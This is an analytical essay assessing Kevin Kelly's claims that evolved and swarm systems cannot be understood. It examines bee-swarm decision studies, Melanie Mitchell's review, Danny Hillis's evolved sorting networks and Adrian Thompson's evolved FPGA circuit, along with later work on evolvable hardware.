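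The student asked about selection, but a maker has other means of control, such as neutering a program before sale, as Ray proposed. Ralph Merkle of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, who worked on designs for tiny self-copying machines, told Kelly that he did not want them to evolve at all and that international law should forbid it. Kelly responds to such restraint in the last line of the chapter by asking whether people have ever resisted temptation before. That is a fair question about human nature, but it has no bearing on whether Merkle's rule would work.

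Evolved designs have continued to surprise their makers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes of such surprises from researchers in evolutionary computation and artificial life. The anecdotes include only surprises that somebody noticed, and they cannot show how often surprises happen.

### Useful without being understood

Kelly's case for accepting opaque systems rests heavily on a short passage about tomatoes. He writes that people do not need to know exactly how a tomato cell works to grow, eat or improve tomatoes, and do not need to know exactly how a massive computational system works to build, use and improve it. This is hard to fault as a claim about use. But in the same entry he calls swarm systems "unadulterated mysteries", in which the trigger of an event is essentially unknowable. The tomato example does not support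 this, because growers could succeed without an explanation of the cell even if a biologist could find one.

Kelly also argues that swarms are mysterious because their causes run in loops, with A causing B and B causing A. Loops make it awkward to name a single cause, but they do not prevent explanation. A thermostat is easy to explain, even though the heater warms the room and the room's warmth switches off the heater. We can still ask what would happen if part of the loop were different, and the arithmetic about the tilting plane was an answer to a question of that kind.

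Kelly also tends to treat an unpredictable system as one that nobody can understand. One counterexample is a rule that takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 1 minus itself, multiplies the result by 4, and repeats the process with the new number. Starting from 0.300, the eighth result is about 0.45, while starting from 0.301 it is about 0.72. A tiny error in the starting number soon makes the forecast badly wrong, although anyone can read the whole rule and see why each step gives the result it does.

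The best test is Kelly's favourite example, the honeybee swarm. Kelly kept bees, and chapter 2 describes how a swarm picks a new home. Scouts dance to advertise the sites they have visited, other bees go to look and join the dance, and the site with the biggest crowd of dancers wins. On who governs this process, Kelly repeats the answer of the entomologist William Morton Wheeler, "The hive chooses".

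Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino studied how a bee swarm decides when to leave for a new nest, and reported their results in American Scientist in 2006. They took swarms to an almost treeless island off Maine, where the bees had to use the nest boxes the researchers provided. A swarm might leave when the dancing scouts agree on a site, or when enough scouts have gathered at one. Faced with two equally good boxes, swarms routinely took off while scouts were still dancing for both, so agreement was unnecessary. The swarms began to prepare for flight once 15 or more bees were together at one of the boxes.

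The researchers then tried to slow the gathering by putting five good boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out among them. Four swarms took 442 minutes on average to leave, compared with 196 minutes with a single box. In another experiment, they offered four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box, which suits a colony better. Nearly all the swarms chose the large one, partly because scouts dance much longer for a better site, so the number of visitors grows faster.

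This is a real explanation, because the researchers changed one part and correctly predicted what the whole would do. It also corrects Kelly, who attributed the decision to the contest of dances. The biologists still did not know how a scout senses that enough others are present. A few hundred scouts are far easier to study than a brain or an economy, so the result does not guarantee that every swarm can be explained, but it shows that a system without a central controller can be understood.

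### The first reviews

Most early reviewers enjoyed the book. Publishers Weekly called it mind-expanding. Kirkus Reviews (1994) found its organisation almost as uncontrolled as the processes it described, but thought it a convincing preview of technology's probable future. In Britain, Rocco's *Formication in the new world* (1994), in the Independent, praised it as "spirited". Catling (1994), in *Beyond the reach of our own understanding*, wrote in the Spectator that he had read it twice and that the annotated bibliography alone was worth the price. He thought Kelly's conclusions were vague, wishful and based more on intuition than on logic, but he was happy to believe them anyway.

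Two years later Susan Stepney, in a short review, rated the book "great stuff" and repeated its ten properties and the clockware rule. Kelly wrote in *Still Out of Control* (2021), a post on his blog The Technium, that the book got very few reviews in America. Criticism of its politics came later.

Melanie Mitchell wrote the most searching review, published in Technology Review in October 1995. She directed the Santa Fe Institute's programme on adaptive computation and believed that methods inspired by biology would be the future of computing, so she did not object to Kelly's subject. She praised his storytelling, especially about the crowd and the flight simulator, and said that his excitement was contagious. She thought the reporting was the strongest part of the book, though it covered too much too thinly and sometimes lapsed into hype.

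Mitchell's main complaint was about Kelly's philosophy. He repeatedly asserts that swarms follow a logic and a kind of causation different from the ordinary ones. Mitchell said she almost knew what he meant, but thought the semi-mystical phrasing made the idea sound more revolutionary than it was. As an example, she took a passage in which Kelly says that "the Net" conveys the logic of computers and of nature, and through them "a power beyond understanding". Her plain restatement kept almost everything except the awe: networks have many connected parts, can spread information over them, are useful for computing and for modelling nature, and are generally hard to analyse mathematically.

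She shared Kelly's wonder at insect colonies and brains, but found this way of writing about networks anti-scientific because it left out the search for mechanisms. She also worried that an almost religious faith in evolution might set off another cycle like the one in artificial intelligence, where promises of thinking machines within ten years had ended in disappointment and dismissal, and might hold back methods that were, in her words, "promising but not proven".

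Mitchell was just as hard on the ending. Kelly closes with a list of good, difficult questions, which she liked, and nine "Laws of God", including "Honor your errors" and "Grow by chunking". He says one can go far as a god by following these laws, though they are not the only ones needed. Mitchell thought they summed up some nice observations about complex systems, but she pointed out that they left all the details for scientists to work out.

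She was a little unfair to the passage about the Net. Kelly introduces it as a "contemplative swarm thought", in the manner of a Zen exercise, so readers should not hold it to the standard of a technical claim. But her charge does not depend on that passage, because Kelly also says in his list of drawbacks, which is in plain prose, that nobody can know what triggers an event in a swarm.

The text contains a serious reply to her. Kelly argues in chapter 2 that studying a single bee will never reveal the hive, and that the only sure way to find out what a complicated system will do is to run it. On this view, a scientist can know every rule the parts follow and still have no shortcut to the behaviour of the whole. He also says that Wheeler meant emergence as a technical, rational explanation, not a mystical one, and he wants more research into the mathematics of swarms. So he could answer that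 he was describing a real limit on analysis and never told anyone to stop looking.

Kelly's reply is strong on prediction, but it fails as the universal law he claims it to be, because analysis sometimes finds a shortcut. One of his own examples of the strange logic of networks is that adding a fourth city to a telephone network can shorten the cable. Simple geometry shows this without anyone having to build the network. If three cities are at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1,000 miles, connecting them along two sides takes 2,000 miles of cable. A fourth city in the middle is about 577 miles from each of the others, so connecting them all through it takes about 1,732 miles, or 13 percent less.

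A system that must be run before its behaviour is known can still be explained. The biologists on the island learned how swarms choose by running swarms and changing one thing at a time. Mitchell and Kelly agreed that such systems are hard to analyse, but she treated the difficulty as work still to be done, while he listed it among the permanent properties of swarms. This difference matters in practice to anyone who builds such a system, because Kelly holds makers responsible for what they build, and a maker who believes that explanation is impossible has little reason to look for a fault before it does harm.

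## Danny Hillis's evolved sorting programs

In the late 1980s, at Thinking Machines, Hillis evolved programs to sort lists of sixteen numbers. The experiment led to Kelly's forecast that nobody would understand the software flying Hillis's aeroplane, but that it would work flawlessly. The sorting task is small enough that most of what Hillis and others said about it can be checked.

### Sorting four numbers

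A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons. Each comparison takes the numbers in two positions and swaps them if the larger one comes first. The sequence stays the same whatever the numbers are. Dobbelaere, in *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*, a web page of record designs, gives a network of five comparisons for four numbers, which is the fewest possible. Here it sorts the list 7, 2, 5, 1:

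| Step | Positions compared | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 5, 2, 7, 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | 5, 1, 7, 2 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1, 5, 7, 2 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | 1, 5, 2, 7 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 5, 7 |

This works for any four numbers, and the reason is easy to explain. After two steps, the number in position 1 is no larger than the one in position 3, and the one in position 2 is no larger than the one in position 4. The smallest number must therefore be in position 1 or 2, and step 3 moves it to position 1. The largest must be in position 3 or 4, and step 4 moves it to position 4. Only the middle two can still be in the wrong order, and step 5 puts them in the right one.

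Testing a network is also easy because, by a theorem, any network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort any list. That takes 16 tests for four numbers and 65,536 for sixteen. A computer can run 65,536 tests in a moment, far fewer than the roughly 21 trillion needed to try sixteen different numbers in every order.

### Two ways of breeding a network

Mathematicians had repeatedly been wrong about how short a network for sixteen numbers could be. In 1962 Bose and Nelson found one with 65 comparisons and conjectured that this was the best possible. Two years later Batcher, and separately Floyd and Knuth, got down to 63, and many people thought that was the minimum. In 1969 Shapiro found a network with 62, and later that year Green built one with 60.

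In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) tried to breed a short sorting network on the Connection Machine, his company's computer with 65,536 processors. His population also numbered 65,536 networks. Each carried two copies of its instructions, as animals carry paired chromosomes. Where the copies agreed, the network made one comparison, and where they differed it made both, so its length could range from 60 to 120 comparisons. Hillis chose the minimum of 60 to match Green's record, so his system could equal that record but had practically no way to beat it.

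Most of the best known designs opened with the same 32 comparisons, so Hillis gave that opening to every network in the starting population and randomised only the rest. In Green's network, the opening compares positions one, two, four and eight apart, in four rounds of eight. Those rounds reduce the 65,536 possible lists of 0s and 1s to 168, of which 17 are already in order.

The program scored each network by the percentage of sample lists it sorted correctly, discarded the worse half, and bred the survivors with near neighbours on a grid. Length was not part of the score. Networks became short because when a parent's two copies differed, its offspring often lacked a comparison they needed.

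After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparisons, the same as Bose and Nelson's. Hillis saw two reasons the networks stopped improving. A decent design would spread until it filled a region of the grid, and almost any change made it worse before it could get better. Most of the test lists had also become easy enough for nearly every network to pass, so the scores no longer separated good networks from slightly better ones.

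He therefore bred the tests too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test lists and scored a point for each list that the network at the same spot on the grid failed to sort. Hillis designed these parasites, unlike the ones in Ray's Tierra, which had appeared without anyone planning them. When a flawed network became common, the lists that exposed its flaw became common too, and the network lost its advantage. Hillis compared the process to hill climbing in his oral history for Web of Stories. A population stuck on top of a small hill has to move on because the tests shrink the hill beneath it.

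The best network evolved with parasites had 61 comparisons. The populations did not tend to get stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations, and each generation took less computing because a few hard tests replaced many easy ones.

| Network for sixteen numbers | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher; Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
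| Hillis, bred without parasites | 65 |
| Hillis, bred with parasites | 61 |

The difference between 65 and 61 comparisons is weaker evidence that parasites helped than it looks. Hillis wrote that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he gave only the best result of each kind, without averages or the number of runs. An earlier draft, *Punctuated Equilibrium Due to Epistasis in Simulated Populations* (Hillis 1988), also conflicts with his figures. It never mentions parasites, yet it describes a run of 500 generations, starting from a random population of 16,384, that found a network with 61 comparisons. That run awarded points for each pair of numbers in the right order, a finer score than counting fully sorted lists, which might explain the better result. The 1990 paper doesn't mention the earlier run.

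### Green's record

No known network sorts sixteen numbers with fewer comparisons than Green's. In a November 2025 version of his page, Dobbelaere listed the record as 60 comparisons and put the true minimum between 57 and 60. His own search program also found a network with 60, and its last three rounds of comparisons were identical to those in Green's. According to *Optimal sorting networks*, an entry in an online list of open problems that its compiler checked in August 2026, the minimum has been proved only for up to twelve numbers.

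Computer search did overtake human designers on longer lists. Valsalam, who combined symmetry with an evolutionary algorithm, noted that the only human designs for more than sixteen numbers were mergers of smaller networks. Dobbelaere's program has since improved on earlier results for every size from 18 to 29. So search can beat people, particularly where nobody has put in the kind of effort Green did, but Hillis's best network was one comparison longer than Green's.

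### How the story changed

In chapter 15 of *Out of Control*, Kelly correctly reported that the final network was one step longer than the human record. But he was wrong that each program began as a random sequence and that only the shortest sorters reproduced. The population started with 32 comparisons from human designs, and the program selected for correct sorting. Kelly took the result as a sign that evolution can surpass ordinary human skill. The network with 61 comparisons beat every human design in the table except Green's, though it built on human work.

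Hillis's own popular account was looser still. In his chapter for Brockman's *The Third Culture*, which Brockman's Edge website reposted as *Something That Goes Beyond Ourselves* (1996), he described picking the best 10 percent from a hundred million random programs and ending up with one that alphabetized perfectly and was far more efficient than anything he could have written by hand. He may have been describing another experiment or simplifying several. But a reader who knows only this version will think that evolution started from nothing and beat every expert, neither of which happened in the published experiment.

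### Reading every line

Hillis added that when he looked at the evolved program, he was "unable to tell you how it works." In *The Pattern on the Stone* (1998), his book explaining computers to general readers, he wrote that he had examined the instructions carefully but had no explanation simpler than the instructions themselves, and he suggested that there might not be one. He told Web of Stories in 2016 that he could see all the lines of code but couldn't tell a story about why they sorted numbers.

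Hillis had no account like the one above for four numbers, in which each step has a purpose. However, a sorting network has no hidden parts, and anyone can work out by hand what it will do to a given list. It is also easy to find out what each comparison contributes by deleting it and seeing which lists come out wrong. Hillis could therefore explain each comparison separately, but he could not summarise how they worked together.

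Hillis's failure to find a summary does not show that none exists. Ray was baffled by his 22-instruction program at first but later worked out how it copied itself. Hillis printed his 61-comparison network in the paper, so others could study it, but he doesn't say in his remarks how long he tried to summarise it or whether anyone else tried. Still, he had designed the experiment and knew the mathematics, so his difficulty is decent evidence that evolved designs can be much harder to summarise than to check.

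### Flying on evolved software

Hillis told Kelly that he would rather fly on a plane running software evolved in this way than on one running software he had written himself. He imagined breeding the flight software while parasitic programs evolved to crash the plane, so that the surviving software would have been "tested ruthlessly".

This argument is partly sound. Nobody can completely test a program of millions of lines, whoever wrote it, and programmers tend to test for the mistakes they have thought of. Evolved tests would find failures that nobody had listed, which partly answers Kauffman's worry about harms the breeder hasn't imagined. But someone still has to define failure, just as the breeder of the maze robots had to count scrapes as failures.

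The sorting experiment does not support the claim about flying, because flight software cannot be tested as completely as a sorting network. Anyone can establish that the 61-comparison network is correct by running it on all 65,536 lists, and the theorem extends the result to every possible input. The same method works for longer lists, although each extra number doubles the work. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a report on an AI agent for research, describes a program that checked a network for 31 numbers on all roughly 2.1 billion cases. There is no complete set of flight conditions to test, and no theorem guarantees that a program that handles some storms will handle all the others.

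If a fault shows up on one flight in 100,000, testers who simulate 10,000 random flights have about a 90 percent chance of missing it. Parasites might find it much sooner, provided the simulator includes whatever triggers it. If the trigger is ice on a sensor and the simulator doesn't model ice, no parasite can expose the fault. Software that survives the parasites has been shown to work in the simulator, and how well it works in real flight depends on what the simulator's builders included.

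Evolving tests can also stop working. If one population gets so far ahead that everything in the other scores the same, selection has nothing to choose between, a problem called disengagement. In sorting experiments, *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) found evidence that less virulent parasites can do better, so the hardest tests may not be the best ones for breeding. A type of test may also die out once most networks pass it, and the networks can then lose the ability to pass it without any penalty. For sorting, a final run through every list would catch this, but there is no equivalent check for flight software.

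In *The Pattern on the Stone*, Hillis said he trusted the process that produced his sorting programs even more than the mathematical tests they had passed, because each program descended from a long line of survivors. But the tests are better evidence than the ancestry. The ancestors survived by sorting better than half of their contemporaries, and the early ones sorted badly. The same process also produced many networks that failed, and only the exhaustive test distinguishes them from the good ones. In the same book he made a narrower version of the flying claim, saying that if a plane's safety depended on sorting numbers, he would trust an evolved sorter over one written by a team of programmers. That would be reasonable for a network that had passed the exhaustive test, but trusting Green's network would be reasonable too.

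Hillis also compared evolved software with human pilots, whom passengers trust without knowing how their brains work. In *Something That Goes Beyond Ourselves* he called a pilot a program produced by "a very similar method". But people's ancestors never flew, so inside a cloud the inner ear can give pilots a false sense of which way is up, and they have to learn to trust their instruments instead. Passengers rely on pilots because of training, licensing and the record of many earlier flights, and because a pilot also wants to get home. Of these, evolved software could match the flight record, but only after many flights.

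Testers can also evolve hostile inputs for a handwritten program that people understand. Many now do something close to this with fuzzers, tools that mutate a program's inputs and keep the ones that trigger new behaviour. If a test fails, a programmer who knows how the code works can find the fault and repair it. Hillis leaves out this option when he compares his evolved programs with software he wrote himself.

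### Parts that evolve faster

In the same 2016 oral history for Web of Stories, Hillis gave a reason to expect evolution to produce things that people can understand. He said that nature works much like an engineer, building modules that interact in limited ways, so that each can improve internally without disturbing its neighbours. Elsewhere in the interview, he said that "the same things that allow nature to evolve it quickly" also make it understandable. We can say that the heart pumps blood and the kidneys clean it because hearts and kidneys are separate parts with separate jobs.

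This differs markedly from the 1995 chapter, in which he stressed how untidily the parts of living things interact and doubted that the brain divides into boxes. It also fits awkwardly with his remarks that day about the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Biologists know how all of its few hundred neurons connect, yet Hillis said that nobody can really explain how its nervous system works. Both may be true, since a body can have organs with clear jobs and still contain one that is hard to understand.

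Hillis argued for modules partly by claiming that a couple of billion years is too little time for evolution to try out combinations of genes, but he gave no calculation. Modularity itself has better support than his explanation of it. National Geographic's *The Parts of Life* (2013) describes dense clusters of genes, with few links between clusters, in animals, plants, fungi and bacteria. It lists easier adaptation as one possible reason, along with efficiency and the drawbacks of too much multitasking.

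Hillis criticised most simulations of evolution for selecting among bags of genes, without the growth and learning that turn genes into a workable animal. A mutation that gives an animal an extra arm also gives it bones, nerves and a blood supply for the arm. In his sorting networks, a mutation pointed a comparison at the wrong position, with no matching changes to the rest of the network. If he is right, his sorting programs may be obscure partly because of how he bred them.

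Batcher's network for sixteen numbers, available since 1964, has clear parts and is easy to describe, but it needs more comparisons than Green's or Hillis's. It sorts each half of the list with 19 comparisons and then merges the halves with 25 more, for a total of 63. Hillis's network needs 61. Green's needs 60, which is the record, so Batcher's uses about 5 percent more comparisons than the best known network.

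## Adrian Thompson's evolved chip

Hillis could read every comparison in his sorting network, and the network would sort the same way on any computer. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit. He had the complete list of its settings, but the list was not enough to understand the circuit, because its behaviour also depended on the particular chip it ran on and the temperature of the room.

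The transistors in a digital chip can take intermediate voltages, but designers normally use them as switches, fully on or off, and a clock gives the switches time to settle before each step. Designers also divide a circuit into parts and limit how the parts can affect each other. Thompson explained in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that to design without such limits, a person would have to solve equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in the circuit. A genetic algorithm needs only a way to score each circuit, so Thompson removed the limits to see what it would produce. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1996) had already cautioned that this freedom "comes at some cost".

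### Two tones and no clock

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a user can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. It had 4,096 cells in a square grid, and he used a 10-by-10 corner. Each cell receives signals from its four neighbours, combines some of them by a simple logical rule, and passes on either the result or one of the incoming signals. Each cell's settings take 18 bits, so 1,800 bits describe the whole corner. No setting could damage the chip, so he could safely load random strings of bits.

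The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by counting the ticks in each cycle, but Thompson supplied no clock and no outside components. Each cell reacts in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. He wrote that many people thought the task would be impossible.

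The algorithm started with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The program bred the other 49 in the usual way, with an average of two or three random bit flips per string.

The score was proportional to the gap between the two average voltages, |V₁ − V₁₀|. A circuit that always gives 5 volts has a gap of 0. So does a circuit that copies its input, because a square wave is high half the time and averages 2.5 volts at either frequency. A circuit that gives a steady 5 volts for the slow tone but copies the fast one has a gap of 2.5, and a perfect circuit has a gap of 5, so partial success raised the score. An earlier rule, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a digital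 1, had failed. Thompson also had to calibrate the rule so that copying scored zero, because small measurement effects had given copying circuits an advantage, and the population had got stuck on them.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| First | A steady 5 volts, whatever the tone |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone, still a copy of the 10 kHz tone |
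| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with odd waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct for both tones, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, without the spikes |

The output had reversed by generation 2,800, which did not lower the score because the scoring rule ignored which voltage was higher. Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000 and saw no further change. At five seconds per test, 250,000 tests take about two weeks, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks. Thompson was busy with another project during the run and wrote that it "consumed no human time", though he acknowledged that developing a scoring rule can be hard.

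### The grey cells

Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. He traced every path that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. A program then picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If performance dropped, the program released the cell; otherwise, it left the cell fixed and tried another. Fixing a single cell in the top-left corner sometimes did too little damage for the program to detect, but the damage added up. Thompson therefore checked these cells by watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

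Only 32 cells remained, and some of them made the experiment famous. Thompson shaded these cells grey in his diagram because they had no wired path to the output, yet holding them at a constant value harmed the circuit. Holding one of the grey cells in the top-left corner constant caused stray pulses, or a slight delay when the tone changed. Holding the one in the bottom-right corner constant severely degraded the circuit, although no neighbour used its result.

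Thompson inferred that the grey cells affected their immediate neighbours by some means other than the normal wires. He suggested that this might happen through the cells' power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing signal in one conductor disturbs another nearby, but he had tested neither explanation.

### Heat, cold and another part of the chip

The chip's case stayed within five degrees of 31.2°C while the circuit evolved. Thompson later heated the chip by putting a 60-watt light bulb beside it, and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At 43.0°C the output for the fast tone, which should have been a steady 5 volts, dropped to 0 for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5°C the output for the slow tone made similar brief jumps to 5 volts. The circuit worked perfectly only over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but it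 got worse gradually outside it.

He also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score, while another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of perfect. After 100 more generations there, the population was perfect again.

In response to these results, Thompson planned to test each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to score it on all of them, so that a circuit relying on the quirks of one chip would do badly. The plan was sensible, but it also shows that the first experiment had not required a circuit to work on other chips or in other conditions.

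### What the magazines made of it

In *Creatures from primordial silicon*, Davidson (1997) introduced the circuit to New Scientist readers as "a lean, mean machine that nobody understands". He explained the scoring and the missing clock well, and reported the narrow temperature range as a serious drawback. He also quoted Thompson as saying, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works."

Davidson exaggerated some of the details. He wrote that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected the cells that had no path to the output, but Thompson's paper reports damage ranging from slight to severe. He also wrote that it had fewer than a tenth of the components a human designer would have used. The paper says only that it probably took up significantly less silicon, and adds that "genius designers" might dispute this.

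More broadly, the article claimed that the work had inspired speculation about technology evolving "well beyond human understanding". Davidson asked several researchers whether people should trust such devices. Inman Harvey, Thompson's colleague at Sussex, wondered who would guarantee an evolved part in an engine control system or a medical device, and who could be sued if it failed. Pierre Marchal, a Swiss researcher in computer architecture, was not worried. Nobody tests every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either, he said, and Intel's customers had used the Pentium for a year before anyone found its bug. He argued that if an evolved chip fails, engineers can add a condition to the score and evolve a better one.

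But the designers of a microprocessor can also reason from its design about cases they haven't tried, and Thompson had no such design. Evolving a better circuit, unlike repairing the old one, produces a replacement that may work in a different way and fail somewhere else, so it has to pass all the earlier tests again. Marchal's answer also left open Harvey's question about who would pay.

Julian Miller and Peter Thomson, part of a group at Napier University in Edinburgh, took a different view of the same technique and hoped to learn new design tricks from it. They evolved lists of logic gates, one level above Adrian Thompson's raw settings. Peter Thomson, who saw an evolved design as something to study, told Davidson that engineers in industry might distrust circuits they could not explain.

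Taubes went much further in *Evolving A Conscious Machine* (Discover, 1998). He met Harvey and Thompson in a pub, where Harvey argued that people deny consciousness to machines partly because they can analyse them, and would find it easier to call an evolved robot conscious because nobody can analyse it. Taubes went on to imagine circuits that evolve anticipation, then a sense of self, then an inner voice, and suggested that later generations might see Thompson's experiment as "the glimmer of the beginning".

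Thompson would not go along with this, telling Taubes, "I don't think the work I'm doing says anything about it." Even if Harvey's argument is correct, it is only about what observers are likely to believe. A 32-cell circuit that tells two tones apart gives no reason to think an unexplained machine is conscious, and Taubes reported that both researchers would say only "maybe" to the idea of a machine that even appeared conscious.

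Taubes also wrote that Thompson's circuits would fail if the temperature changed by a few degrees, or if he moved them to an apparently identical chip. Thompson had measured a ten-degree working range, with performance declining gradually beyond it. When he later tried the tone circuit on another chip of the same type, it performed worse but did not fail completely. Taubes also reported a failure that is not in the paper. Some of Thompson's circuits had come to depend on electrical activity in the computer that ran the genetic algorithm, and one failed during a public demonstration when he slightly changed the computer's program.

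### Taking the circuit apart

Thompson spent part of the next two years investigating the circuit with Paul Layzell, another Sussex researcher, and they published their findings in 1999. They asked narrower questions than whether they "understood" it, above all whether it would keep behaving properly after the tests ended.

They first drew the circuit as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate, which was only an approximation. Some gates ignore their other inputs when one input has a certain value. An OR gate, for example, outputs 1 whenever any input is 1. In the drawing, gates of this kind broke all the feedback loops in two of the circuit's three parts each time the tone went high. Those parts stopped changing within 20 billionths of a second and stayed still until the tone went low again. The third part, which held the output, also settled.

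The output changed only after the tone went low. Within 200 billionths of a second, it moved to the correct level for the pulse that had just ended. That pulse had lasted half a thousandth of a second for the slow tone and a tenth of that for the fast one. The circuit was therefore responding to the pulse's length, although nothing seemed to happen in the circuit during the pulse.

The two researchers found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during each pulse. They routed internal signals one at a time to an outside pin and saw no activity. They built a trap on the chip to catch pulses too short to see, and it caught none. These tests counted against an explanation Thompson had given Davidson, that the feedback loops made delayed copies of the tone that interfered with the original.

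Next they tried to reproduce the circuit elsewhere. A computer simulation never worked, even when they varied the delays between its parts. A version built from separate small chips didn't work either. Then they went back through the evolutionary run to the first circuit that had responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, that ancestor oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its logic diagram was identical to that of its immediate predecessor, which could not tell the tones apart. The two differed only in details that should make no difference to a digital circuit, such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

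By the end they could explain most of what happened after a pulse. The first part of the final circuit started to oscillate in one of two ways, and the other two parts turned this brief difference into a steady output. The process depended on signals arriving at the right moments. All the grey cells lay on or beside the paths of those signals, and changing the delays in a simulation caused errors like those caused by interfering with the grey cells. So the grey cells, which had seemed the most mysterious, were making fine adjustments to the timing.

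The main puzzle was now how the first part of the circuit kept some trace of the pulse's length while everything was still. Thompson and Layzell guessed that a small, unintended store of electric charge slowly filled or drained during the pulse, but they could not confirm it. They ruled out several alternatives, including heat produced by the circuit itself.

Many retellings have kept the older explanation. In 2018, Lehman and colleagues still attributed the result to subtle electromagnetic coupling. The grey cells may alter the delays through coupling, but the delays don't explain how the circuit can measure a pulse.

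### Safe without a full explanation

Thompson and Layzell thought an unconventional circuit could be useful before anyone had fully explained it, as long as someone had analysed the relevant risks. One such risk is that a circuit works for a long time and then suddenly changes its behaviour. Simple systems with feedback can do this without any outside cause, and a genetic algorithm that tests each candidate for five seconds will not detect it.

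Their analysis led them to conclude that long-term trouble was very unlikely in the tone circuit. Every time the tone went high, the whole circuit returned to the same fixed logical state, so errors in its loops could not build up over hours or days. This is a better argument than a longer test would have been, because it covers periods nobody observed. But it does not cover ageing or temperature changes, which could affect the unexplained timing mechanism.

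For critical uses, Thompson and Layzell suggested surrounding a complicated circuit with a simpler one that engineers could check thoroughly. If the simple circuit detected a failure, it would reset the complicated one to a safe state. The designer then needs to know how the complicated circuit can fail, which requires less knowledge than explaining it completely. Thompson and Layzell explained some parts of their own circuit, failed to explain another, and still established something useful about the whole, whereas Kelly had listed "nonunderstandable" as a single property of swarm systems.

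### Evolved hardware since Thompson

Research on evolved circuits continued at Sussex and elsewhere. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes an attempt by Layzell and Jon Bird to evolve an oscillator from a handful of transistors. One circuit worked as a radio, producing the required signal by picking up the hum of a nearby computer. The score rewarded a signal at the output regardless of its source.

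The same article describes a more useful product, an antenna that NASA's Ames Research Center had evolved for a satellite. It looked like a bent paper clip, fitted inside a cubic inch, and took 10 hours of computing on 35 machines. Jason Lohn, who led the group, said some engineers wanted to know what was inside a design, and added, "Those are the people we can't really help". But an antenna is a favourable case for his view, because engineers can measure its signal in every direction and no hidden state builds up inside it.

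As a general method, evolved hardware disappointed its supporters. In *Challenges of evolvable hardware*, Haddow and Tyrrell (2011) concluded that after 15 years it was still solving problems of the size and complexity that evolutionary computing had managed at the start, and that the results seldom competed with traditional designs. They repeated this conclusion almost word for word in *Evolvable Hardware Challenges* (2017).

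In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) argue that experiments like Thompson's stopped for nearly two decades largely because Xilinx, soon after his experiment, discontinued the series of chips he had used, whose settings it had documented openly. Manufacturers then began to encrypt their formats, so researchers no longer knew which bit controlled what. This does not explain why other kinds of evolved hardware, which did not need those chips, also remained a small field.

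The work became possible again after outsiders decoded the configuration format of a cheap chip made by Lattice. Whitley and colleagues evolved an oscillator on one of these chips and copied it to three others of the same model. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. When they refrigerated the original chip to 7°C, it gave no signal until it had warmed for several minutes. A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported a new tone discriminator on a Lattice chip, evolved with a set-up that could try more than 130 times as many configurations per second as earlier set-ups.

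A manufacturer of mass-produced devices cannot use a circuit that works on only one chip. Whitley and colleagues say that most researchers therefore evolve circuits in simulation, which leaves out the quirks of individual chips. They consider this wasteful because the quirks might be useful. But leaving them out makes it possible to copy a design, which matters more for most products than saving a few dozen cells.

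The amount of searching required is another obstacle. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) credits evolvable hardware with repairing faults in working circuits, but notes that the search has to start afresh for every circuit and that the number of possibilities grows with the circuit's size. Its own method trains a neural network once, then uses it to assemble and repair circuits.

Engineers who still use genetic algorithms often give them much less freedom than Thompson did. In *Real Time Evolvable Hardware for Optimal Reconfiguration of Cusp-Like Pulse Shapers* (2024), the algorithm chooses four numbers for a circuit that people designed. Those numbers take 40 bits, which allow about a trillion combinations, while Thompson's 1,800 bits allow a 542-digit number of combinations. The engineers give up the chance of a strange and compact circuit, but they know what each of the four numbers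 does.

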